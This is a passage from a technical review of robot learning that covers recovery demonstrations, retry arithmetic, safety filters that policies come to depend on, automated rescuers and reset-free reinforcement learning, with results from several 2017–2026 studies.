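Hu and colleagues suggest that a RaC policy could be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Undeserved credit would again be possible there, but the second rule should limit it, because an attempt that ends after the operator corrects an early step never receives the final reward.

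### What another try is worth

A policy that can return to a familiar state gets another try. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability that n tries all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.6, the failure rate is 40% after one try, 16% after two and 6.4% after three. Retrying helps more in tasks with many steps. Suppose hanging a shirt takes five steps, and each try at a step has an 80% chance of success. With one try per step, the robot hangs the shirt 33% of the time. This rises to 82% with up to two tries per step and 96% with up to three.

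*Recova* (2026) fits this pattern. It added separate recovery skills to a policy that operators had already improved with takeovers. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points on stacking rings and on packing a pencil box, where one misplaced piece blocks everything after it. It rose by 5 points on two tasks with mahjong tiles, where the policy already succeeded in at least 80% of trials.

The formula also assumes the robot always gets back to a familiar state. If it does so after only 90% of failed tries and p = 0.6, the failure rate after three tries is 10.6% instead of 6.4%. Even with unlimited tries, the failure rate would be 6.25%.

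Many policies rarely benefit from a second try. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) measured the share of successes by robots with multi-fingered hands that came after a failed first grasp, without anyone resetting the scene. The share was at most 0.8% for the arm-mounted comparison policies, but 14.1% and 19.4% for the paper's own two policies, which learned to grasp through reinforcement learning. A policy can therefore learn to retry without a person demonstrating recoveries.

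### When the next try fails the same way

A robot's successive tries are seldom independent, because it is likely to make the same movement if it returns to the same position and sees the same image. *VLCP* (2026) describes this in failed runs of a VLA, which typically stalled or repeated its error, for example by closing the gripper just behind the object each time.

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model wrote and revised the control code for a robot that stacked cubes. One revision added a second grasp after a miss, but success did not improve. The retry used the same position offset as the first try, so the gripper approached from the same angle and depth. The model then varied the offset between tries, fixed a placement error this caused, and reached 83% success.

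*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes slips, which are failures that repetition can fix, from traps, which it can't. In one simulated trap, a key opens its lock only when turned counterclockwise, so repeated clockwise turns never help. FastWAM, one of the robot policies tested, had trained only on successful attempts, and it solved 6.5% of 31 test cases on the first attempt and the same 6.5% within three. Three independent tries at that rate would have solved about 18%, although this comparison rests on only two solved cases.

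Even without traps, an average success rate can make retries look more useful than they are. Suppose a policy always succeeds from half of its starting positions and succeeds 20% of the time from the others. Its average is 60%, as before, but it fails in 26% of cases after three tries because it only retries from the difficult positions.

Memory can help when the robot has to try something different. *MemBodied* (2026) tested this with a task in which the robot had to find the correct orientation of batteries by trial and error. After a wrong try, the meter returned to rest, so the camera image no longer showed what the robot had tried. A policy without memory made a median of four more attempts and finished the task in 8 of 20 runs. A policy with memory finished in 20 of 23 runs, usually on the next attempt.

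RaC's policy has no such memory, because it receives only the current camera images and the robot's state. Its attempts still differ slightly, because it generates each movement from random noise and probably does not back up to exactly the same position every time. That variation may be enough when a hanger narrowly misses a collar, but it would be less useful for finding out which way a battery goes in.

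### RaC's results

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real tasks for two robot arms (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a takeout box) and on one simulated task, assembling three parts. They compared RaC with HG-DAgger and with training on full demonstrations, using 60 trials per policy on the real tasks and 100 in simulation. Operators did not take over during the trials, and each trial ended at the first failure the robot could not undo.

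RaC outperformed HG-DAgger on the real tasks. For hanging a shirt, the researchers also compared it with published results from two other systems.

| System | Training data for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | about 89 hours | 75.0% |
| Seed GR-3 | 116 hours | about 63.6% |

An uncut two-hour video on RaC's project page shows a full evaluation of 60 trials, 48 of which (80%) succeeded. This is unusually good evidence of unaided performance because viewers can check that nobody took over.

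The claim that RaC needs a tenth of the data comes from comparing results across different laboratories, robots and policies. Hu and colleagues estimated the 89 hours by assuming one minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations, and estimated Seed GR-3's success rate by measuring the bars in a published chart. That robot also had to turn its base toward the clothes rack. In a more reliable comparison within their own laboratory, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations on the shirt task. RaC's recording budget leaves out attempts that the policy completes alone, although an operator has to watch those too.

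Across training rounds, the average number of recoveries in successful trials rose almost linearly with the success rate. This fits the retry arithmetic, since a policy that can recover turns some difficult trials into successes that include several recoveries. But later rounds also had more training data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recovering. It also doesn't mean that making a policy retry more often would raise its success rate.

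Successful trials on the simulated task also took longest with RaC, because they included these recoveries. Policies trained on full demonstrations had the shortest successful trials, probably because they succeeded only when nothing went wrong. In one exception, the arms kept pressing too hard until the part went in.

### Rewinding the robot before the correction

RaC's operators steer the robot back themselves. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) automates this part. The robot stores its states from the last 3 seconds, and the operator can hold down a button to return it to one of them, then demonstrate the step from there. A separate network, Task Sentinel, detects from the camera image whether each step is complete and requests help if a step takes too long.

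The policy trains only on the stretches under human control, which exclude the automatic rewind. It therefore gets a new example of the step but usually no example of how to return to the start of the step. The recording can still show how to recover an object, because, as *WALL-SS* (2026) points out, moving a robot back does not necessarily restore the objects to their earlier positions. When Genie Centurion's robot misplaced a slice of ham while making a sandwich, the operator rewound the arm and then picked up the ham again, so the recording showed how to recover the ham.

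Wang and colleagues compared rewinding with taking over directly on the sandwich task, starting from a weak and a strong policy. They scored each policy over 10 trials, giving 1 for full success and partial credit for unfinished sandwiches.

| Method | Starting from 20% success | Starting from 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Take over directly | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Rewind first | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The proposed explanation is that a weak policy needs examples of getting out of failures, while a strong one benefits more from clean examples that help it succeed on the first try. The second difference is small, less than one full success in ten trials. If the explanation is right, rewinding late in training raises the success rate without teaching the robot much about how to recover.

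Genie Centurion's final scores averaged 0.93 across four tasks, compared with 0.38 for ordinary demonstrations. It needed 44.5% as many frames as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they allowed takeovers during these tests. The partial credit suggests that operators did not step in when the robot failed, but does not prove it.

One operator also supervised two robots with Task Sentinel's help. The robots spent only 4% to 7% of the recorded frames waiting for the operator, but adding the second robot did not double the training data. The operator controlled 47% of the frames when the policy succeeded 40% of the time, and 27% when it succeeded 80% of the time. Two robots therefore produced roughly 0.94 and 0.54 seconds of usable data per second of recording, while an operator steering a single robot without pause would produce 1. Any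 saving in operator time has to come from each second of data being more useful.

### Filming people as they recover

Recording recoveries with a robot is slow because someone has to create a failure, steer the robot out of it and reset the scene. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had people perform most of the recoveries with their own hands while wearing one camera on the head and one on each wrist. The person sets up a failure, such as a brush that has missed its tube, and then corrects it. This produced an average of 516.5 usable recoveries per operator hour, compared with 49 using a remotely controlled robot. Both figures allow for setup, resets and discarded recordings.

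A robot cannot copy these recordings directly, because grippers and hands move differently. EgoRecovery reduces each short stretch of corrective motion to four numbers, which describe how much movement remains and how it is spread over time, but not its direction. The network learns to predict these numbers from both human and robot recordings. It also estimates whether the robot currently needs to recover, and this estimate determines how much the numbers influence the robot's actions. The robot learns the direction of movement and how to handle contact from its own recordings.

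The main experiment used four tabletop tasks: inserting the brush, sweeping up trash, placing a disk in a groove and stacking two cubes. Each policy ran 80 trials from normal starting positions and 80 from staged failures, all without takeovers. The robot had up to five minutes per trial and could retry a movement, but returning to its initial pose to start over counted as a failure.

| Training data for each task | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
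|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 human recoveries, without EgoRecovery's method | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, with EgoRecovery's method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The zero in the first row is strong evidence that successful demonstrations alone may teach no recovery. Adding 300 filmed human successes to the demonstrations left it at zero. In the earlier dishcloth test, however, a policy without recovery data escaped from some of the error states, so the result depends on the task and the policy.

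Human recordings helped little until the robot had some recoveries of its own to learn from. After that, adding human recordings helped more than using the same operator time to collect more robot recoveries. At the measured rates, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones take about 1.6 operator hours to collect, and training on them led to 85.0% success from failures. Training on 80 robot recoveries, which take the same time to collect, led to 60.0%. Ge and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

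Some of the improvement from normal starts (37.5% to 56.3%) may come from having more robot data of any kind. Adding 50 robot recoveries doubled the number of robot recordings, and no comparison added 50 more robot successes instead.

### Staged and real failures

Hu and colleagues chose takeovers over staged failures because a person staging failures may miss the mistakes a particular policy makes, which change as it learns. Wang and colleagues tested a related approach, in which people disturbed the scene while demonstrating. This approach scored 0.82 on inserting a connector, compared with 0.90 for Genie Centurion, but only 0.03 on typing, where Genie Centurion scored 0.95. Disturbances may imitate a misaligned part fairly well, but they are probably a poor substitute for the errors a robot makes when typing.

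EgoRecovery's test failures came from the same families as its training failures, which Ge and colleagues list as a limitation, so its 85% doesn't establish that the training helps with real mistakes. A stricter test would start from failures the policy had caused, or from recorded execution errors like those in the benchmark *RoboRecover* (2026). The 80% success from normal starts is indirect evidence that the training also helps with real mistakes, since the policy had to handle its own errors in those runs.

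RaC's operators step in when failure seems imminent, and the two rules do not make them wait longer. Their recordings may still contain few serious failures, such as a hanger on the floor.

### Failures that retries cannot fix

The robot cannot recover from some failures. In EgoRecovery's trials, the robot failed if it knocked over the tube, spilled trash outside the bin or pushed the lower cube out of place. Failures like these cause the 6.25% failure rate that remained after unlimited tries in the earlier example. More retries cannot reduce that rate, but a better first try can. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it falls to about 2%.

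Recovery data can improve a policy, but so can longer training on ordinary demonstrations. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) raised their average score on 50 simulated tasks from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year. They had concluded that their earlier policy was undertrained, and they spent most of their effort training the new one longer and more efficiently.

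A robot can also keep retrying without succeeding. In *VLCP*, a system that rewrites its control code as it works, 55 of 75 pick-and-place attempts included a failed grasp, and the robot recovered in only 27.3% of those. Some near misses pushed the object away, and repeated misses could use up the time allowed.

A generous time limit can hide a low chance of success on each try. Under EgoRecovery's five-minute limit, a robot that needs 30 seconds per try gets ten tries. If the tries were independent and each had a 20% chance of success, the overall success rate would be 89%. A robot that usually succeeds on the first try could have the same success rate, but it would finish much sooner and have fewer chances to break something.

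## Automatic rescuers that are kept or removed at deployment

Human takeovers are hard to control in experiments because different operators rarely step in at the same moment, and one operator may treat the same situation differently on different days. An automatic rescuer follows fixed rules, and researchers can switch it off without changing anything else. They can then use the drop in performance to measure how much the policy relied on it.

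In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies in simulation, with several kinds of automatic override or with none, and tested them with the override on and off. They concluded that training with overrides "always runs the risk of forming dependence". Some overrides handed control to a backup controller when the robot was about to leave a safe region, which resembles a human takeover. Others changed the policy's action as little as possible.

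### The closest safe action

A safety filter of the second kind looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy controls a robot's velocity, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to: speed toward each obstacle ≤ α · h

Here u is the velocity the robot will carry out, h is its distance from a safety margin around the obstacle, and α sets how fast it may approach. With α = 3 per second and 0.30 meters left, the robot may approach at up to 0.9 meters per second. After a twentieth of a second at that speed, it is 4.5 centimeters closer and the limit has dropped to about 0.77 meters per second. The robot therefore slows down as it gets closer and never enters the margin. A filter for a team adds a similar limit for every pair of robots, so it needs every robot's proposed velocity.

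A proposal below the limit passes through unchanged, but proposals to approach at 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 meters per second all become 0.9, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. This is what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, as described earlier. A critic that learns from proposed actions therefore cannot rank these proposals.

Some programs build the filter into the policy network as its last layer so that training can account for the correction. Because of aliasing, making an unsafe proposal slightly less unsafe does not change the executed action, so the policy's training signal in that direction is zero.

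### Switching the filter off

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, wanted to use a safety filter during training but not at deployment. For a team of twenty robots, their filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's state and proposed action. Their policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and used only what that robot could sense nearby.

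In their simulations, disc-shaped robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, with obstacles in the middle. The filter stayed on throughout training, and no robot collided. The researchers then tested the trained policies without the filter.

One policy was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains a critic alongside the policy. With three robots and four obstacles, it collided in 98.3% of 300 test episodes, yet every robot reached its goal. The policy had learned the task but relied on the filter to avoid collisions. This is much clearer evidence of dependence than a policy that also fails at the task. The reward included a 30-point penalty for hitting an obstacle or another robot, but the filter prevented every collision during training, so the policy never received it.

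Implicit Q-learning (IQL) did much better, colliding in 8.0% of episodes. It never uses the critic to rate actions that are absent from the log. The policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than usual for their state. Gadipudi and colleagues trained IQL on the executed actions, so every action it copied was safe.

The SAC policy learned from proposed actions, so the comparison changed both the algorithm and which actions were logged. It doesn't show how SAC would have done if trained on executed actions. The researchers also didn't train a policy without a filter, so the results don't show how often SAC collides after learning from its own crashes.

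IQL's remaining collisions probably came from missing training data. The filter kept near-failures out of the data, as early human takeovers do, so the policy had no example to follow when it drifted into one. With 16 robots and two obstacles, a more crowded scene than any in training, the SAC and IQL policies both collided in every episode.

### Training on invented near-collisions

The remedy is to run the filter on situations that never occurred. At each training update, a program assembles 256 states. About 40% are invented, with robots placed within 0.6 meters of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading toward it. The others are recorded states, half of them with random changes to the robots' positions and speeds. A simple goal-seeking controller proposes an action in each state, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to reproduce the corrected action. This resembles DAgger,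 except that no robot has to visit the states.

The table shows the effect of adding these filter answers. All tests ran without the filter, and the policies had trained with three robots.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SAC and filter answers | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
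| IQL and filter answers | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Filter answers only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Copying the filter's answers eliminated collisions in the familiar scene even for SAC, whose critic still learned from proposed actions. The copying was evidently enough to outweigh the critic's inflated values there. IQL made less difference than it appears to in the first two rows, although it roughly halved collisions with 16 robots.

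The policies also became more cautious, but removing the filter accounts for little of the loss, because the filter itself gets only about 95% of robots to their goals in this scene. Giving reward more influence over training raised the share of goals reached to as much as 97.9%, but the collision rate with 16 robots in the scene rose to 36%.

Across six settings with one or three robots, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Each setting had 300 episodes, so the true collision rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 1%. Policies that received the positions of everything in the arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. They cut through narrow gaps where the policies that sensed only their surroundings waited.

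Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm from imperfect copying. If a velocity-controlled robot never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than v, it never gets further than v/α past the edge of the margin. With α = 3 and a margin of 7.5 centimeters, it can exceed the limit by up to 0.225 meters per second without hitting an obstacle. Errors do not build up over a long task, because inside the margin the limit becomes negative, which means the robot must back away.

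Turning this into a collision probability requires assuming that the training states cover those the robots meet later. The guarantee is also weaker for robots that control their acceleration, as in the table. At the control rate used, the extra error from acting in discrete steps can use up most of the margin, so the evidence for these robots comes from tests.

Of 18 flights with three or five small drones and no filter, 17 ended without contact. In the other, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so the flights did not test the policy with onboard sensing.

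### Penalizing the correction

A penalty for being corrected can also make aliased actions earn different rewards. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who warned that policies may come to depend on a filter, subtract from the reward the squared size of each correction, multiplied by a weight. In the example with a limit of 0.9 meters per second, a proposal of 1.0 would lose 0.01 times the weight, and a proposal of 2.0 would lose 1.21 times the weight. This gives training a signal to reduce unsafe proposals even though the robot's movement stays the same.

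They tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure eight, with a maximum score of 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The scores with the filter on are almost the same for weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Someone choosing by those scores alone would pick a weight of 1 and get a drone that could barely follow its path without the filter. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowers the score with the filter by 3.4 points but raises the score without it by about 180. That gain is large enough to be convincing, even though the averages come from five training runs per weight and the score without the filter at weight 10 varied widely, with a standard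 deviation of 50.

The penalty preserved the drone's ability to fly but did not make it safe. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure eight, so following the path perfectly meant leaving that area. Without the filter, every version left it, though less often with larger penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter.

Penalties can also fail in crowded scenes. Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, which penalizes proposals that exceed the filter's limits or that the filter has to change. CBF-RL worked well with a single robot. With four obstacles and three acceleration-controlled robots that sensed only their surroundings, collisions occurred in 44.0% of episodes and only 11.4% of robots reached their goals. Keeping the filter on did not help more robots reach their goals, so removing it was not the cause of the low rate. Every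 route through the crossing passed close to a robot or an obstacle, so the penalty discouraged all of them.

### The case for never removing the filter

If the filter stays on the robot permanently, dependence on it may not matter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training with a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A policy that is optimal with the filter on performs as well as the best policy that never does anything unsafe.

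A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so any safe policy behaves the same with or without it. The best score with the filter is therefore at least as high as the best score a safe policy can get without it. It cannot be higher, because the filter lets only safe actions through.

This requires a filter that blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. Training must start from safe states, the physics and the reward must not change, and the same filter must run at deployment. The theorem does not cover the policy without the filter. With 0.30 meters left to an obstacle, a policy that proposes 2.0 meters per second scores exactly as well under the filter as one that proposes 0.9. Both can be optimal under the theorem, but the faster one would crash without the filter.

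Perfect filters are also hard to build. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact calculation is impractical for systems with more than about six state variables. Their test problems had over 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. One filter used the network's estimate of whether the current state was safe, and let some violations through. Another simulated whether the robot could still come to a safe stop, and no violations occurred in five training runs on each of two driving tasks. Policies trained with either filter scored as well as or better than policies trained without one.

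Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, applied the idea to a contest between four-legged robots. Each robot tries to cross the other's line first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained their policy with a learned filter and kept the filter on during play. The policy won 76.5% of simulated games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The best rival policy, trained without a filter, won 56.0%.

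The researchers also added the filter to the rival policies after training. This made them safer in the symmetric contest and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, three of the four rivals won less often with the filter, and the strongest rival's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%. A policy can therefore also perform worse when given a filter that was absent in training. Switching on a filter likewise lowered the score of the drone trained without one from 222.1 to 200.2.

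These results support using the same arrangement in training and deployment. They provide little evidence of how well the winning policy would do alone, because Wu and colleagues never switched its filter off. The violations in 10% of games show that a learned filter does not catch everything, so a policy that relies on one for safety is exposed to the filter's mistakes.

In other designs, the policy is meant to depend on the filter, so removing the filter would defeat the purpose. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through its filter and deploys the two together, with no safety term in the task reward. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy also decides how long to wait before its next control action, and a permanent override makes long waits safer. That policy needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than one without the override.

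### Replacing the operator with a program

Safety filters prevent collisions, but they may never step in when a robot arm keeps missing a socket, because the arm may never do anything unsafe. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a program that takes over when the robot stops making progress. A network estimates how promising the current situation is, and the program takes over if this estimate has risen too slowly over the last eight steps. It then searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation that later improved, and steers the robot toward the improved state. A person can still take over if this fails or the robot does something unsafe.

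On five tasks with a real arm, HIL-SERL combined with this program succeeded in 88% of tests, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL alone. People controlled 14.6% of training steps with the program and 34.3% without it. With only 20 tests per task, the difference in success could easily be due to chance, but the reduction in human work is substantial.

It is unclear how well the policy would work without the program. Deng and colleagues describe the program as active at deployment, replacing the policy's action whenever its estimate of trouble passes a threshold, but they do not say whether it was on during the success tests. If it was, the 88% is an assisted success rate, with the program acting as the operator.

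*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same university, provides better evidence. Its scheduling program chooses among the learned policy and two kinds of help. One steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration. The other, CodePolicy, runs a sequence of programmed movements based on where a vision system locates the objects. The scheduler learns from experience which choice works best, with a small penalty for each call for help.

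A scheduler that found a reliable helper could keep using it without ever testing whether the policy had improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve stretches of training in which the policy must work without automated help. The policy passes if it covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next stretch, while leaving the path or triggering a safety stop shortens it.

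They compared the systems on five tasks, with 60 tests per task.

| System | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene no longer succeeded more often than HIL-SERL, which is another reason to doubt the earlier difference. People controlled only 0.8% of UniIntervene++'s training steps, but people and programs together controlled 56.0%, slightly more than the 54.0% that people controlled under HIL-SERL.

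Testing the policy alone can show whether it became less dependent on its helpers as it took over more of the work. Lin and colleagues did this at several points in training on one task, moving a ring. The policy's success rate alone rose from zero to 88.3%, while its share of control rose from 35.8% to 90.5%. This is good evidence that it learned to do that task without its helpers. The final success rate reported for the task is also 88.3%, which suggests that the final tests on the other four tasks may also have used the policy alone, but Lin and colleagues do not say so.

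The robot still needed CodePolicy's help during training. Without it, success on the ring task and on folding a towel was zero, because the robot rarely achieved a success to learn from. The researchers did not try removing the unassisted stretches, so how much those contributed to the policy's independence is unknown.

### What carries over to human operators

Human operators are slower than a filter and miss more, so some failures enter the data. Suppose an operator misses one dangerous approach in ten, and each miss ends in a collision with a 30-point penalty. Dangerous approaches then carry an average penalty of 3 points, which a critic can learn. With a filter that never fails, the average penalty is zero. The 98.3% collision rate is therefore probably close to a worst case and a poor estimate of the usual effect of human takeovers.

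Action aliasing carries over only if the program stores the policy's proposed actions during takeovers, which HIL-SERL does not do. The gap in the data carries over whether or not it does, to the extent that operators act before the robot gets into trouble.

The argument for a permanent rescuer is much weaker when the rescuer is a person. The theorem requires a rescuer that steps in only when necessary, never misses and never changes. Human operators meet none of these conditions, and they also take breaks. If the operator in the earlier socket example is away for one attempt in ten, overall success drops from 98.5% to 95.7% for the careful approach and from 96% to 88.4% for the hasty one, so the gap between them grows from 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points.

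Some of these remedies are easier to apply to human operators than others. Gadipudi and colleagues' method queries the filter 512 times after every simulation step, which is more than any person could answer. A network trained to imitate the operator could answer instead, but it would be least reliable in near-failures, because the operator rarely let them happen. Penalizing the size of the correction requires only a log of the robot's proposed action and the operator's replacement. However, a person does not choose the closest acceptable action, so the size of the correction partly reflects the operator's style.

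The unassisted periods in UniIntervene++ may be the easiest part to copy. An operator can agree not to touch the controls for a few seconds where a failure would do no damage, and extend this period as the policy improves.

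## Human resets between attempts and policies that learn to undo their own work

Even a policy that completes attempts without help may need someone to put the plug back on the table afterward. Most robot learning methods assume that someone or something does this after every attempt. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangements: a person resets the scene by hand, or engineers script a movement, add a second robot or build a mechanical device. Scripted resets are often brittle, so a person still has to watch the robot.

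When a person resets the scene between attempts, the policy does not have to recover from its failures. If the plug rolls into a corner, the attempt fails, but the person puts the plug back in its usual place before the next one, so the policy never has to retrieve it. The policy also practices from only a narrow set of starting arrangements.

Results rarely include the work of resetting the scene, because the intervention rate leaves it out. In a training run of one million steps with 200 steps per attempt, someone has to reset the scene 5,000 times. At 20 seconds per reset, that takes almost 28 hours, as long as the robot spends moving if it takes ten steps per second. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that the standard setup "hides the costs of assuming oracle resets", meaning resets that always work and take no effort.

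### Needing resets to learn and needing them to work

A policy can need resets during training and still work without them once deployed. For example, a robot might learn to insert plugs with the help of 5,000 resets, but nobody has to restore the scene on a production line where a feeder supplies each new plug. Another policy may still need resets in deployment because it succeeds only from its usual starting arrangement and, after its first failure, can't continue until someone restores that arrangement.

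Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training from a narrow set of starting states can produce policies "reliant on environment resets to recover". Their evidence comes from EARL, the benchmark that Sharma, Xu and colleagues introduced. In one of its simulated tasks, a gripper carries a mug to one of four coasters. The researchers trained one policy with a reset after every attempt and two others that mostly had to set up their own attempts. When they tested all three from starting positions spread evenly over the whole space, performance fell by 37.4% for the policy trained with frequent resets and by 14.3% and 2% for the others.

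This result comes from one simple task, but it fits the idea that resets limit what a policy can handle. The cause is probably the narrow range of starting states, not the resets themselves. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a simulator, where resets require no human work, to start attempts from many different arrangements of robot and objects, and its policies learned to recover when something went wrong. A person could also vary a real robot's starting arrangement, but each reset would take more work.

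### What happens when the resets stop

The simplest way to avoid human resets is to let the robot continue from wherever the last attempt left it. Standard reinforcement learning performs poorly under these conditions, even when nothing can break or fall out of reach. In one simulated task, a robot has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, a policy that catches the ball once earns the maximum reward by keeping it there, so the robot stops practicing the catch. When tested with the ball hanging below the cup, the policy failed.

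Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of removing resets with a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target position and angle. When the policy received the object's exact position and a hand-written reward, it needed about 200,000 steps to reach a set level of training performance with resets, and 500,000 without. When it had to learn from camera images, it needed 800,000 steps with resets and never reached that level without them.

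Even the 500,000 figure makes the policy look better than it was, because it describes performance during training. The object stayed near its target for most of the run, so the policy had little training data from other positions and did very poorly when tested from them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reset "encodes some prior information about the task", because it exposes the policy to the states it will have to succeed from.

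In the EARL study, Sharma and colleagues lengthened the time between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000 for two simulated animals. A running cheetah performed much worse, although it can in principle keep running forever. Learning became unstable because the chain of Bellman targets can grow to 200,000 links between resets. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps largely solved the cheetah's problem. It did not help a fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish can practice reaching the target again only if it first swims away.

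The main tasks in the EARL benchmark allowed a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, while ordinary training on the same tasks resets every 200 to 1,000. With rare resets, a standard method's success rate fell from 80% to 32% on the mug task, and from 100% to zero on the door-closing and peg-insertion tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that because EARL still includes some resets, it doesn't show how learning would proceed without any.

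Large pretrained policies have the same problem. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 16 simulated tasks that involved putting an object on a plate or similar target. Each task lasted 80 steps, and several tasks shared a scene, so a mistake in one carried over to the next.

| Scene reset after | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 65% | 65% |
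| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

Part of the loss came from the arm's starting pose. The demonstrations used to pretrain these models usually begin with the arm in the same pose, but here each task began wherever the arm had stopped. Moving the arm back to its usual pose before each task, which doesn't require a person, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every 4 tasks and by 10 points when it was reset every 32.

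Wu and colleagues found that policies trained with a reset after every four tasks did better with unfamiliar object positions and task sequences than policies trained with a reset after every task. This agrees with the mug result and suggests that untidy scenes are useful practice as long as the policy still succeeds often enough to learn from them.

### Reward during training and the quality of the final policy

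A robot that sits at its goal collects plenty of reward while learning little, so EARL scores the training run and the resulting policy separately. Continuing policy evaluation measures what the robot achieves while it learns:

average reward per step over the whole run

Deployed policy evaluation takes a copy of the current policy at regular intervals and tests it from the normal starting arrangement. The test attempts do not enter the training data. Each copy's score is:

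expected sum of γᵗ · (reward at step t)

Adding up the gap between these scores and the best possible score shows how quickly a method arrives at a good policy.

Reward during training and the success rate of the final policy can rank methods in opposite order. On the mug task, the standard method with rare resets earned 0.012 reward per step during training, more than any method designed to work without resets, but its final policy succeeded only 32% of the time. A method called VaPRL earned 0.009 per step, and its final policy succeeded 98% of the time. VaPRL spends much of its time moving the mug away from the coaster so that it can practice again, which lowers its reward during training. On the door task, VaPRL did better than the standard method on both measures.

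The right measure depends on the job. A cleaning robot that learns in the home where it works should be judged by how clean the home stays. For a robot that trains in a laboratory and then goes to a factory, the final policy matters more. But a high deployed score doesn't show that a policy can keep working without resets, because every test begins with a freshly arranged scene. CRONOS comes closer to testing this because it also gives its policies several tasks in a row and counts each task they don't finish in time as a failure.

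### Leave No Trace

If nobody resets the scene, the robot can learn to do it. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together, alternating between them. A forward policy attempts the task and earns the task reward. A reset policy then earns reward for returning the robot and objects to their starting arrangement. Each policy has its own critic.

The reset policy's critic also works as a safety check. Before the robot carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, the program looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If it is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy:

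abort if Q_reset(state, proposed action) < Q_min

Suppose the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for returning the plug to its starting place and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its Q-value is the probability that the reset will succeed. With a threshold of 0.4, the forward policy can slide the plug across the middle of the table, where a reset would succeed 95% of the time, but not toward the edge, where the chance is 30%.

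The threshold can also keep the robot from completing the task. Early in training, the reset policy may have only a 25% chance of pulling an inserted plug out of the socket, so the program stops the forward policy just before it inserts the plug. The reset policy then practices from half-inserted positions. Once it has more than a 40% chance of pulling the plug out, the program lets the forward policy finish the task.

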